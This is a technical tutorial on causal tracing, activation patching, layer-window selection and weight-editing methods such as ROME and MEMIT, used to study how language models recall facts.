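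Running both tests takes about twice as much compute as running one, but some recent work does so routinely. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how a model deals with time horizons, reports restoration and disruption for every pair of prompts, each on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). It starts with a basic check that the procedure works, then compares layers, then token positions.

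### What to put in place of an activation

Someone who wants to disrupt a component has to replace its output with something. There are three common choices.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the activation carried | The model may never produce a zero there |
| Average over many prompts | Whatever distinguishes this prompt from the average | It removes unrelated information along with the fact |
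| Value from another prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | It misses whatever the prompts share |

Setting an activation to zero can move it far outside its normal range. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output lies between 4 and 6 on almost every prompt. Later layers were trained with a value of about 5, so changing it to 0 may disturb them even if the entry has nothing to do with the Space Needle. Replacing it with the average, 5, avoids that particular problem. Replacing it with the value from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, perhaps 5.3, keeps it within the normal range and changes only what depends on the landmark.

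The second prompt also lets the researcher choose which information to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in". Taking activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, and taking them from an Italian version of the sentence tests where it represents the language. Two prompts that differ only in whether they say "the city of" or "the country of" isolate the relation.

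Even a value from a real prompt can produce an unnatural state, because the rest of the network is still processing a different sentence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3, measured how unnatural the altered vectors were. It recorded how much each one differed from the original in direction and length, then compared those differences with the ordinary variation across 3,000 trials. It did the same at a neighbouring control position. The vectors had moved about as far from normal at both positions, but the model's stated confidence responded very differently, so general disruption could not explain the result.

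An experiment can still be valid if an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such departures are common across intervention methods and sometimes harmless, and focuses on identifying the harmful ones.

### Which token to change

To study factual recall, most researchers intervene at the last token of the subject, but Meng and colleagues found exceptions, which are a good reason to test the other subject tokens too. For example, intervening on "Electric" alone would wrongly suggest that the model does not need the subject to place Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo.

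The choice of which tokens to corrupt matters just as much. In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when they corrupted only the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with nearly every combination of method and measure. The second "John" determines which name is right, and the earlier names are the ones available to copy. For a factual prompt, the equivalent would be to corrupt the subject in one experiment and the relation in another.

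### Blocking attention between tokens

The interventions so far change what a token's vector contains. Geva and colleagues instead cut the connection between tokens, a method they call attention knockout. Before a head's attention weights go through softmax, the researcher sets the score for a chosen pair of tokens to minus infinity:

attention weight = exp(−∞) / (sum over the allowed positions) = 0

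The final token then receives nothing directly from the blocked token in that layer, and the head distributes its attention over the remaining positions. Geva and colleagues blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking a range of layers makes it harder for the information to cross just before or after the block.

This is how the researchers obtained the drops in probability behind the three-stage account, but part of each drop came from blocking attention to the prompt's first token, which does considerable damage in GPT models whatever that token is. When they left the first token open, blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by at most about 40%, instead of 60%. Blocking attention to the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered it by less than 5%, instead of about 20%. The effect of the relation still peaked in earlier layers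 than that of the subject, so the correction affects the original figures more than the account of when information moves.

The researchers also checked which subject token supplies information to the final token. The answer's probability usually fell by 50 to 100% when they blocked attention to the last subject token along with most of the others, but it usually didn't fall much when they blocked attention to all the subject tokens except the last.

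A further experiment tested whether the final token depends on the subject's later, richer vectors. The researchers gave attention in the upper layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, without the changes made by the intervening layers. Attention then produced the right answer up to 50% less often. Doing the same to the other words had a weaker effect, which suggests that their vectors are usable much earlier.

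Attention knockout is a disrupting test that blocks only the direct route from the subject to the final token. If "city" has already taken in information from "le", that information can still reach the final token through "city". Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may also have reached the final token in layers before the blocked ones. The subject's information may therefore have been necessary even if the drop is small, although a large drop does show that the direct connection mattered.

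### Mixture-of-experts models

Many newer models use a mixture of experts, which replaces a layer's single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. Restoring that sum can show that the layer matters, but not whether one expert or several were responsible.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, extended causal tracing to single experts. They added noise to the subject and restored each layer's expert output at the final token, measuring the logit difference between the true object and CounterFact's false one. They chose the most promising layer on 128 facts and tested it on another 128. Within that layer, they defined an expert's contribution as the difference that silencing it makes:

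contribution = layer output − layer output without the expert

They calculated this in the clean and corrupted runs and added the difference to the corrupted run. They kept the router's choices fixed throughout, so the model could not switch to other experts.

| | Qwen3 30B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts active for each token | 8 | 2 |
| Selected layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
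| Gain from restoring the whole output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert compared with other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, restoring the whole output multiplied the ratio between the true and false objects' probabilities by about 2.5. Expert 69 accounted for 51.4% of the gain, and the rest came from elsewhere in the layer. The expert's contribution was specific to the fact, because inserting its contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032). Restoring the expert's contribution never made the true object the model's top answer.

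In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one. The router's chosen pair did better than other pairs, by 0.303 on average, so the effect came from the combination. Layer 21 also did slightly better than layer 19 on the second set of facts, which suggests that a broad band of layers is useful.

The two models differ in their training, tokenizers and test facts as well as in their experts, so comparing them cannot show why one has a standout expert. The experiments also restored activations only at the final token. The results are therefore evidence about how the model produces its answer late in the process, but they don't show whether particular experts retrieve the fact at the last subject token, where tracing in ordinary models found the early peak.

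### Spoken and pictured subjects

In speech, even finding the subject is difficult. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 with further training on speech. It converts audio into sound tokens that do not line up with words. The researchers turned the factual prompts of Meng and colleagues into synthetic speech and used an alignment program to find where the voice says the subject's name. They added noise to the tokens from that part of the audio, ran the usual restorations, and grouped the results by the corresponding written words.

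With written prompts, the traces nearly matched those of the original Llama 2, so training on speech had left the earlier pattern intact. Spoken prompts produced much weaker and more spread-out effects, though some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues could not tell whether the model recalls facts differently from speech or whether imprecise alignment had made the traces less sharp. An automatic transcriber also got 19% of the words in the synthetic prompts wrong, many of them probably names. Because the researchers measured the raw change in probability, lower confidence in spoken answers would by itself have made the effects smaller.

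Results for images suggest that changing the type of input does not always weaken the pattern. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) applies a faster, approximate form of activation patching to models that accept images. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the early layers at the subject's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt mattered both when the subject was named and when it was shown in an image. Three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, did not show this pattern. The underlying language models used their early MLPs to recall facts about a written name, but the LLaVA models did not use them in the same way for an image.

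## Choosing which layers to include

A layer window is a set of adjacent layers on which one intervention acts at the same time. Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten layers at a time when they traced facts in GPT-2 XL. Geva and colleagues blocked attention over nine adjacent layers in that model and over five in GPT-J. A wide window usually produces a larger effect than a narrow one, but it makes it harder to tell which of its layers matter. Testing many windows also makes it likely that some will show an effect by chance.

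### Width, centre and stride

A window's width is the number of layers it covers, and its centre is the layer researchers name when they report the result. Hase and colleagues define a window of width three at layer l as layers l − 1, l and l + 1. They use a width of five by default, so their tracing result for layer 15 of GPT-J comes from layers 13 to 17. A window of even width has no middle layer, so a ten-layer window "around layer 17" could mean layers 12 to 21 or 13 to 22. Giving the first and last layers is clearer.

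The stride is the distance between the starts of successive windows. At a stride of one, neighbouring ten-layer windows share nine layers. For a model with L layers, a width w and a stride s,

number of full windows = (L − w) / s, rounded down, + 1

A 32-layer model has 23 full windows of width ten at a stride of one. A stride of five gives only five windows, which saves computation, but the last one ends at layer 29, so the sweep misses layers 30 and 31.

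A window centred near the first or last layer can extend beyond the model's layers. A researcher can skip these incomplete windows or clip them, so that a five-layer window centred on layer 0 acts only on layers 0 to 2. Clipped windows contain fewer layers, which tends to make effects at the ends look smaller for reasons unrelated to recall.

Including the first layer can also produce large effects that are not specific to factual recall. Zhang and Nanda found large effects at the first three layers of GPT-2 XL with five-layer windows, but set them aside because the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. Only the windows centred on those layers (0, 1 and 2) include that MLP.

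The same number of layers also covers a different share of each model. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of GPT-J. Geva and colleagues used nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which are much closer shares, at 19% and 18%.

### Why a single layer often shows little

In GPT-2 XL, restoring the whole vector at the last subject token in layer 15 raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points, while restoring one layer's MLP output barely raised it. The whole vector is a running sum, and an MLP output is only one term in it. If ten MLPs each contribute part of the fact, then after one is restored, the other nine still receive input computed from the noisy name.

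The original tracing study proposed that information about the subject builds up across layers. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, drawing on earlier evidence that reordering a model's layers changes its behaviour little. If they are right, there may be no single layer to find, and a wide window of layers reveals a contribution spread across them.

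Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects in GPT-J grew as the window widened, and they too concluded that information accumulates gradually. They also looked for facts with concentrated effects, meaning that at most three layers besides the strongest one reached half of the peak effect. Only 74 of 652 facts met this condition, but that count probably understates how many facts depend on very few layers. With five-layer windows, a single decisive MLP would raise the effect at all five layers whose windows include it, and the condition allows only four.

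### Joint effects and summed effects

Restoring a window of ten layers would have a larger effect than restoring one layer even if the layers' separate effects only added up. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the effect of a window was larger than this sum. Using their 145 pairs of factual prompts, they restored each MLP output of GPT-2 XL separately at the last subject token, then added up the effects of neighbouring layers. For a window of five layers centred on layer 4, for example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6. They then restored the same layers together and compared the highest summed effect with the highest joint effect in the middle of the network.

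When layers were restored together, the peak effect was 1.40 times the peak of their summed separate effects for a width of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. These tests used noise corruption and measured answer probability, as the original tracing study did. In the other combinations of width, measure and corruption, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak. The separate effects peaked only weakly in the middle layers, or not at all. Restoring layers together therefore accounts for much of the peak's prominence in the original maps.

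Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes, though they call both speculative. First, when a researcher restores only one MLP, the next few layers still receive corrupted information and can pass it on. Restoring the whole window prevents this within the window. Second, several layers together may do something that none can do alone, such as raising the right answer's score by a decisive amount.

Here is an invented example of each cause. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 to 14 each add one unit of evidence for "Seattle" when the researcher restores their clean outputs. In model A, each unrestored MLP later in the window removes 0.1 units of the evidence that a restored MLP added. In model B, nothing removes the evidence, but the attention head that reads it responds only to the amount above 0.5 units.

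| MLP outputs restored | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Layer 11 only | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Layer 12 only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Layer 13 only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Layer 14 only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the five separate effects | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| All five layers together | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Joint effect divided by sum | 1.25 | 1.80 |

The separate results for model A also misleadingly make layer 14 look the most important. All five MLPs add the same amount, but no later MLP in the window can undo what layer 14 adds.

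The choice of measure can create a gap between joint and summed effects even when the layers don't interact. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the logit difference is −4 in the corrupted run, and that restoring each of five layers adds 1 to it. Restoring one layer then raises the right answer's probability from 0.018 to 0.047, and five such gains add up to 0.15. Restoring all five together raises the probability to 0.73, a gain of 0.71, nearly five times the sum. The choice of measure can't fully explain the gap in GPT-2 XL, because Zhang and Nanda generally found one with logit difference as well.

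The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If any one of five layers were enough to restore the full answer, the separate effects would add up to five times the joint effect. Reporting both figures lets readers tell whether the layers depend on each other or can replace each other.

Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when individual layers seem to have small effects. If one layer stands out, the researcher can make a more precise claim. If none does, the single-layer results still provide a baseline for judging the window's effect.

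### Choosing a band by tracing and severing

Some experiments require choosing one band of layers rather than mapping all of them. MEMIT, the editing method that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes new facts into the MLPs of several adjacent layers. To choose the layers, they traced 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring the vector at the last subject token one layer at a time. They then repeated the severing test from the GPT-2 XL study, first for attention and then for the MLPs.

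Severing attention did not change the results, but severing the MLPs changed them substantially, though this effect was smaller after layer 8. The researchers chose layers 3 to 8, and layers 6 to 10 for the larger GPT-NeoX model.

The gap at a layer measures how much the MLPs above the restored vector contribute. This method assumes that a wide gap means the layer's own MLP is important, which is only roughly true. Suppose only the MLP in layer 8 contributed. Restoring the vector after any of layers 0 to 7 would show a gap, but restoring it after layer 8 would not. The method would therefore select layers 0 to 7 and leave out layer 8.

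The MEMIT paper also compares edits to five sets of layers, four in the region with strong tracing effects and one among the late layers. Editing more layers improved every score, and editing the late layers gave considerably worse results. This is good evidence against choosing the late layers, but it doesn't establish exactly where the band should start and end.

### Trying candidate bands

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) studies how editing a fact changes the internal features of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. To choose a band of layers where MEMIT works well, Friedman and Song used tracing to look for the layers where severing the MLPs and severing attention differed most in effect. They also applied MEMIT to eight candidate bands, using the same 1,000 CounterFact records each time, and chose layers 3 to 10.

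A trial like this measures what matters to someone editing a model, but it can find only the best of the bands it includes. A 26-layer model has 351 possible bands of adjacent layers, counting all widths. The band where edits succeed may also be the wrong one for the experiment if the aim is to learn which layers the model uses in ordinary recall.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested every layer individually in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They found that editing one fixed layer usually worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer separately for each fact. On CounterFact, one fixed layer of GPT-2 XL gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.987, compared with 1.000 for the best layer per fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, where the figures for Gemma 3 were 0.854 and 0.930. Part of any such gap is due to chance, since some layers will do best on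 a given fact by luck.

Other recent work finds that choosing layers for each fact helps. *HiEdit* (2026) trains a system to select layers in Llama 3 8B over many successive edits. Editing the layers it selects works better than editing random ones, especially for leaving other facts unchanged and retaining earlier edits. In a sample of 32 facts, the system favoured layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases.

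However, the gains can be small or mixed. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), choosing layers for each input in Gemma 3 gave an edit success rate of 96.0%, compared with 95.2% for layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% for the last three layers. Choosing layers for each input also scored highest on the generalisation measure that the researchers emphasise (76.3%, compared with 75.0% and 70.9%), but lowest on the paper's other generalisation measure (91.1%, compared with 93.3% and 93.1%).

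These results don't directly contradict those of Datta and colleagues, who chose layers by whether the requested edit succeeded. A fixed layer may be good enough to make an edit succeed and still be worse at preserving earlier edits. For an experiment on recall, a fixed band has the advantage of giving every fact the same intervention. If each fact has its own band, the selection method becomes part of what the experiment tests.

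### Scaling a band from another model

The cheapest method is to take a band from another model and move it to the same relative depth:

relative depth = layer / (number of layers − 1)

With layers numbered from 0, the GPT-J band runs from 0.11 (3/27) to 0.30 (8/27) of the model's depth. The table shows where these fractions fall in the two other models for which researchers chose a MEMIT band.

| Model | Layers | Band scaled from GPT-J | Band the researchers chose |
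|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 5 to 13 | 6 to 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 10 |

Scaling places the start of the band about right, but it places the end three layers too early in one case and three layers too late in the other. Friedman and Song chose their band slightly differently from the MEMIT researchers, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models.

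The method assumes that models do the same work at the same relative depth. The best support comes from a different task. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) traced how two vision-language models, one with 28 language layers and the other with 36, read values from bar charts. They compared how the effect of restoring activations changed with relative depth in each model. The correlation between the two models averaged about 0.90 across nine kinds of intervention.

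Models with similarly shaped curves can still have different cut-offs. When the researchers restored information about the chart's axis, the effect fell to half its starting value at a relative depth of 0.815 in Qwen2.5-VL but 0.657 in InternVL3.5. Scaling from Qwen2.5-VL would put this point at about layer 29 of InternVL3.5, but it was at about layer 23. Datta and colleagues also found that the best layers to edit were similar across datasets for the same model, but fell in different parts of the network in different models. A scaled band is a reasonable starting point, but it needs testing on the new model.

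### Using statistics from each layer

A researcher can also measure something in every layer without intervening and choose the layers where it is strongest. The measurement might be how well a probe recovers the city from the subject's vector, or how highly the right answer ranks when the researcher converts that vector into vocabulary scores. The band of layers used with the Jacobian lens, a method that links each vocabulary word to a direction in a layer, also comes from such statistics. This approach assumes that the layers where information is easy to read are the ones where changing it matters. Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that a probe can recover information that later layers never use.

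Some editing methods choose layers using statistics that don't require reading the answer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly each layer's MLP responds to a fact and divides by the size of the layer's weights, so that large weights alone don't produce a high score. It then edits the highest-scoring layer and its two neighbours. This assumes that the layer with the strongest response is the most relevant to the fact, but an MLP could respond strongly to a famous name without supplying the attribute in question.

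Datta and colleagues choose which layer to edit using gradients, which show how small changes to a layer's weights would affect the probability of an answer. For each fact, they calculate two gradients at each layer, one for the old answer and one for the new answer, then multiply them entry by entry and add up the results to get a score. They choose the layer with the highest total score over a sample of facts. This was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying edits at every layer.

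On a question-answering dataset, rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 0.985 for the chosen layer and averaged 0.854 for three random layers. In Gemma 3 the figures were 0.954 and 0.820. In Llama 2 they were 0.963 and 0.958, so almost any layer would have worked about as well. A comparison with random layers is worth including whatever the selection method, because without it a successful result may be little evidence that the chosen layers were better than others.

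### The cost of searching

Searching over several window widths takes many runs. A 32-layer model has 32 full windows of width one, 30 of width three, 28 of width five and 23 of width ten, for a total of 113. Testing all of them on 1,000 facts with ten draws of noise takes 1.13 million runs, even at a single token position.

The search also produces false positives. If no window had an effect and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, about six would appear significant by chance (0.05 × 113 = 5.65). Repeating the search at several token positions or with several measures would produce more.

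That average holds even though the windows overlap, but the overlap makes false positives cluster. Neighbouring windows share most of their layers, so if one passes by chance, others near it probably will too. Some searches will find no false positives and others will find several together. A run of significant results from layer 12 to layer 18 can therefore be one chance result counted several times rather than independent confirmation.

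The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each window would need a p-value below 0.05/113, or about 0.0004. This protects against false positives but could hide a real but modest effect. It is stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between windows.

A shuffling test accounts for the overlap. For each fact and window, the researcher measures two gains, one from restoring the fact's own clean activations and one from inserting those of an unrelated fact. If the window carries nothing specific to the fact, the two gains should be interchangeable.

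1. For each fact, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two gains, and apply the same decision to all 113 windows.
2. Average the difference between the gains over the facts, and record the largest average among the windows.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Accept a window only if its real average difference is larger than 95% of the recorded values.

Swapping all the windows together preserves the correlations between their results. If some windows are much noisier than others, the researcher should first divide each window's average by its standard error. Otherwise, the noisiest windows will determine the threshold for all of them.

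### Choosing on some facts and testing on others

The window with the largest measured effect in a search probably ranks first partly by chance, so that measurement is likely to be too high. With 113 independent windows and no real effects, the largest measured effect would average about 2.5 standard errors above zero. Overlap between windows reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

The usual solution is to choose the window using one set of facts and measure its effect on another. The researcher then runs only one test on the second set, so the result needs no correction for the search over windows. Datta and colleagues chose layers using 10% of each dataset and tested them on the other 90%. The layer that did best on the 10% was often also the best on the 90%, and when it wasn't, its performance was very close to the best layer's.

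Niu and colleagues chose layers using 100 questions, then tested those same layers on another 400 questions about different charts. They also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole charts instead of individual questions, since questions about the same chart aren't independent evidence.

When factual-recall prompts are split into one set for choosing layers and another for testing that choice, all prompts about the same subject should go in the same set. Otherwise the researcher could choose a window of layers using "The Space Needle is in the city of" and then appear to confirm it with a paraphrase. When calculating margins of error, 200 facts with five wordings each should count as 200 observations, not 1,000.

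Friedman and Song compared their eight bands on the same records, which makes the comparison fair but probably makes the best band's score slightly too high. This error matters less for them than it would in a study of how well the edits work, because they were choosing a setting for other experiments. Reporting the success rate of layers 3 to 10 would require new records.

The second set of facts can serve this purpose only once. If the chosen window fails and the researcher tries the runner-up on the same facts, those facts become part of the search. For the same reason, the researcher needs to decide the window's width, the stride, how to treat the end layers and which measure to use beforehand.

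### What a window effect supports

Suppose that restoring the MLP outputs in layers 12 to 21 brings back "Seattle", and that the effect also occurs with new facts. This shows that the ten outputs together carry enough information to restore the answer in the corrupted run, but not that each one contributes or that the model needs all ten. Zhang and Nanda therefore describe such results as "the joint effects of the full window". The same limit applies to disruption. When Geva and colleagues set ten early MLPs to zero, most of the subject's attributes disappeared, which showed only that the model depended on something in that set.

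The layer at the centre of the best window may contribute nothing. Suppose that recalling a fact requires layers 12 and 20 and no others. The only ten-layer windows that contain both are layers 11 to 20 and 12 to 21, so the map would peak around layer 16, even though that layer does nothing. Hochman and colleagues found that the layers needed to recall a fact are often not adjacent, so this case is plausible.

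A researcher can narrow the claim by testing smaller windows inside the successful one, or by leaving out one layer at a time. If the effect remains without layer 16, that layer wasn't necessary. But these tests don't always give each layer a definite share of the effect. In model B above, restoring all five layers has an effect of 4.5. Restoring each layer on its own has an effect of 0.5, which adds up to only 2.5 across the five layers. Leaving out any one layer reduces the joint effect by 1.0, which adds up to 5.0.

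## Editing weights in one layer or several

Editing a layer's weights tests whether the layer can store a new fact that the model recalls every time someone asks for it, while changing an activation tests what the layer contributes on one prompt. Meng and colleagues devised Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test weight edits in a single layer, after causal tracing led them to the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Their later method, MEMIT, edits several layers. Both methods treat an MLP as a memory.

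### A matrix that maps keys to values

An MLP's first matrix and nonlinear function produce a vector k, which the second matrix, W, turns into the MLP's output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues call k a key and v a value. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower, and the value contains what this MLP adds about it, perhaps including its city.

One matrix serves many keys and can usually return the right value for each only approximately. Meng and colleagues therefore assume that training has found the matrix W that minimises the total squared difference between Wk and v over all stored pairs of key k and value v. This is an idealisation, since language models are not trained on lists of keys and values, but it gives a formula for the change to W.

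### The ROME update

To change the Space Needle's recalled location to Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle, a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and a change to W that alters the values for other keys as little as possible.

1. **Key.** Run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the keys at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues put 20 random openings of five or ten tokens before the name, so that the average depends less on context. Without them, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
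2. **Value.** Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the real output at that token. A penalty on KL divergence for the prompt "Space Needle is a" discourages changes to what kind of thing the subject is.
3. **Other keys.** Summarise them in a matrix C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys. (This is a covariance matrix without the means subtracted.) The original keys are unavailable, so the researchers estimated C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text.
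4. **Change.** Solve for the new matrix W′, as follows.

Write k\* and v\* for the new key and value, and let V hold the values that belong to K. Because W minimises the squared error on the existing pairs, it satisfies

WC = VKᵀ

W′ has to minimise the same error while meeting the condition W′k\* = v\*. Imposing the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

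Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C leaves

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying by k\* and using the condition then gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The change to W has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. W's output for every other key k therefore changes by a scaled copy of the change meant for the Space Needle. The scaling factor is k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which equals 1 for the Space Needle's key and should be near 0 for all other keys.

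Here is an example with two-entry vectors. Let the first entry of a value stand for Seattle and the second for Paris. W has rows (3, 2) and (0, 0), and the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so its value is (5, 0). The edit should make it (0, 5). The matrix also stores four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1)

k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 1.25

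Λ = (−5, 5) / 1.25 = (−4, 4)

The change has rows (−1, −4) and (1, 4), so W′ has rows (2, −2) and (1, 4). The last column of the table shows the same edit with C left out of the formula.

| Key | Old value | After ROME | After an edit that ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), Space Needle | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| (1, 0), four copies | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| (0, 1), one copy | (2, 0) | (−2, 4) | (−0.5, 2.5) |

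Both edits install the new fact. Over the five stored keys, the total squared error is 40 with C and 62.5 without it. ROME gets the lower total by changing the output less for the common key and more for the rare one, so the output for a landmark with a key near (0, 1) would move most of the way to Paris.

### Spreading a change over several layers

MEMIT drops the strict condition that the new key must return exactly the new value. Meng and colleagues instead minimise the squared error over old and new pairs together, which lets them insert many facts at once:

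change to W = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R holds the differences between the values they should return and the values they return now. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect existing associations. With C₀ equal to C in the example above, the Space Needle's value would move only 56% of the way to its target, from (5, 0) to about (2.2, 2.8). Raising the constant preserves more of the original behaviour but makes the edits less effective.

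To divide the work among layers, MEMIT first finds a target vector z for the top layer of the band, L, at the last subject token. Like ROME's value, z comes from gradient descent with the weights fixed. If h is the vector currently at layer L, the MLP at layer l has to supply

share for layer l = (z − h) / (L − l + 1)

In GPT-J the band is the six layers from 3 to 8. If the gap between z and h were a single number, 12, the target for layer 3's edit would be 12/6 = 2. If that edit closed the gap by only 1.5, the target for layer 4 would be 10.5/5 = 2.1, and so on up to layer 8, where the target would be the whole remaining gap.

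MEMIT edits the lowest layer first, runs the model again to get new keys and a new gap, then moves up one layer. The order matters because an edit to layer 3 changes the vector that enters layer 4, which changes the key that layer 4 computes for the Space Needle. Calculating both edits from the original model would fit layer 4 to a key that no longer occurs.

Even so, the edited model may not reach z. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) attributes some failed edits to the approximation in the weight update. A researcher can check this by putting z directly into a run of the unedited model. If that run outputs "Paris" but the edited model doesn't, the fault is in how the vector was written into the weights, and the failed edit isn't evidence that the layer can't affect the answer.

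### Sweeping an edit across layers

In a layer sweep, a researcher applies the same edit at each candidate layer, restoring the original weights each time. The researcher keeps the facts, the new objects, the number of optimisation steps and the test prompts the same, but recomputes the keys, values and C for each layer. Because vectors differ in length from layer to layer, a limit on the size of the edit is fairer if it is relative to the original vector's length than if it is fixed. For GPT-J, MEMIT caps the shift at three quarters of that length.

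Meng and colleagues ran ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18. At earlier or later tokens, the edits carried over poorly to paraphrases, damaged neighbouring facts, or both. (Whether tracing predicts the best layer in general is a separate question.)

A sweep ranks layers for one editing method, and another method may need a different layer. These are the layers that Meng and colleagues used for ROME and for two kinds of further training on the new fact:

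| Method | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | GPT-J (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18 | 5 |
| Further training of one MLP matrix | 1 | 21 |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 0 | 0 |

The training layers were chosen by sweeps over 50 facts, partly based on how well neighbouring facts were preserved, so the choices are approximate. Still, one cannot tell from this table where a fact is located.

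On 7,500 CounterFact records, the three methods gave these pass rates in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Further training with a cap | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The methods differ little in the first column. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model with capped training gave his field as medicine or physics depending on the wording. An editor called MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight change, made the model also give medicine as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. ROME avoided both errors.

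CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts change the subject and keep the relation, so they don't detect damage to other facts about the same subject. ROME is prone to such damage because it computes its key from text that ends with the subject's name. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the edited MLP supplies the vector that promotes "Paris" whichever fact about the Space Needle the prompt concerns.

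*Precise Localization of Memories* tested ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J on a benchmark where more than 99% of the prompts for unrelated facts keep the edited fact's subject. ROME's edits succeeded 99.2% of the time, but the model kept its old answers to other questions in only 37.4% and 33.1% of cases on the two tests. MEMIT's edits succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the model kept 53.2% and 40.7% of its other answers. In the paper's example, after an edit that makes Los Angeles the next Olympic host city, the model also names it as the previous host.

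Neighbourhood prompts can also serve as a control when identifying which changes inside the model are related to the edited fact. Friedman and Song applied MEMIT to 500 facts in Gemma-2-2B, one at a time, and compared the model's internal features before and after each edit. In a simple comparison, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly active. When they included only features that changed more than 99% of features did on neighbourhood prompts, 14.0% remained.

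### Knowledge neurons

A much narrower kind of edit targets single neurons, each of which is one entry of the key. An earlier method used gradients to find two to five "knowledge neurons" for a fact, then set them to zero, which has the same effect as deleting their columns of W.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to grammar, where the right answer is clear. In BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of plural words, including ones the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". But the model still gave the grammatical word a higher probability in 94.8% of sentence pairs, down from 100%. In three other sets of sentences, the drop was 2.0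 to 2.7 percentage points.

Knowledge-neuron edits also worked poorly on facts. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the share of edits that produced the new answer ranged from 1.66%, for GPT-J on CounterFact, to 47.86%, for T5-XL. By contrast, ROME succeeded in more than 96% of cases on each of Niu and colleagues' own sets of facts.

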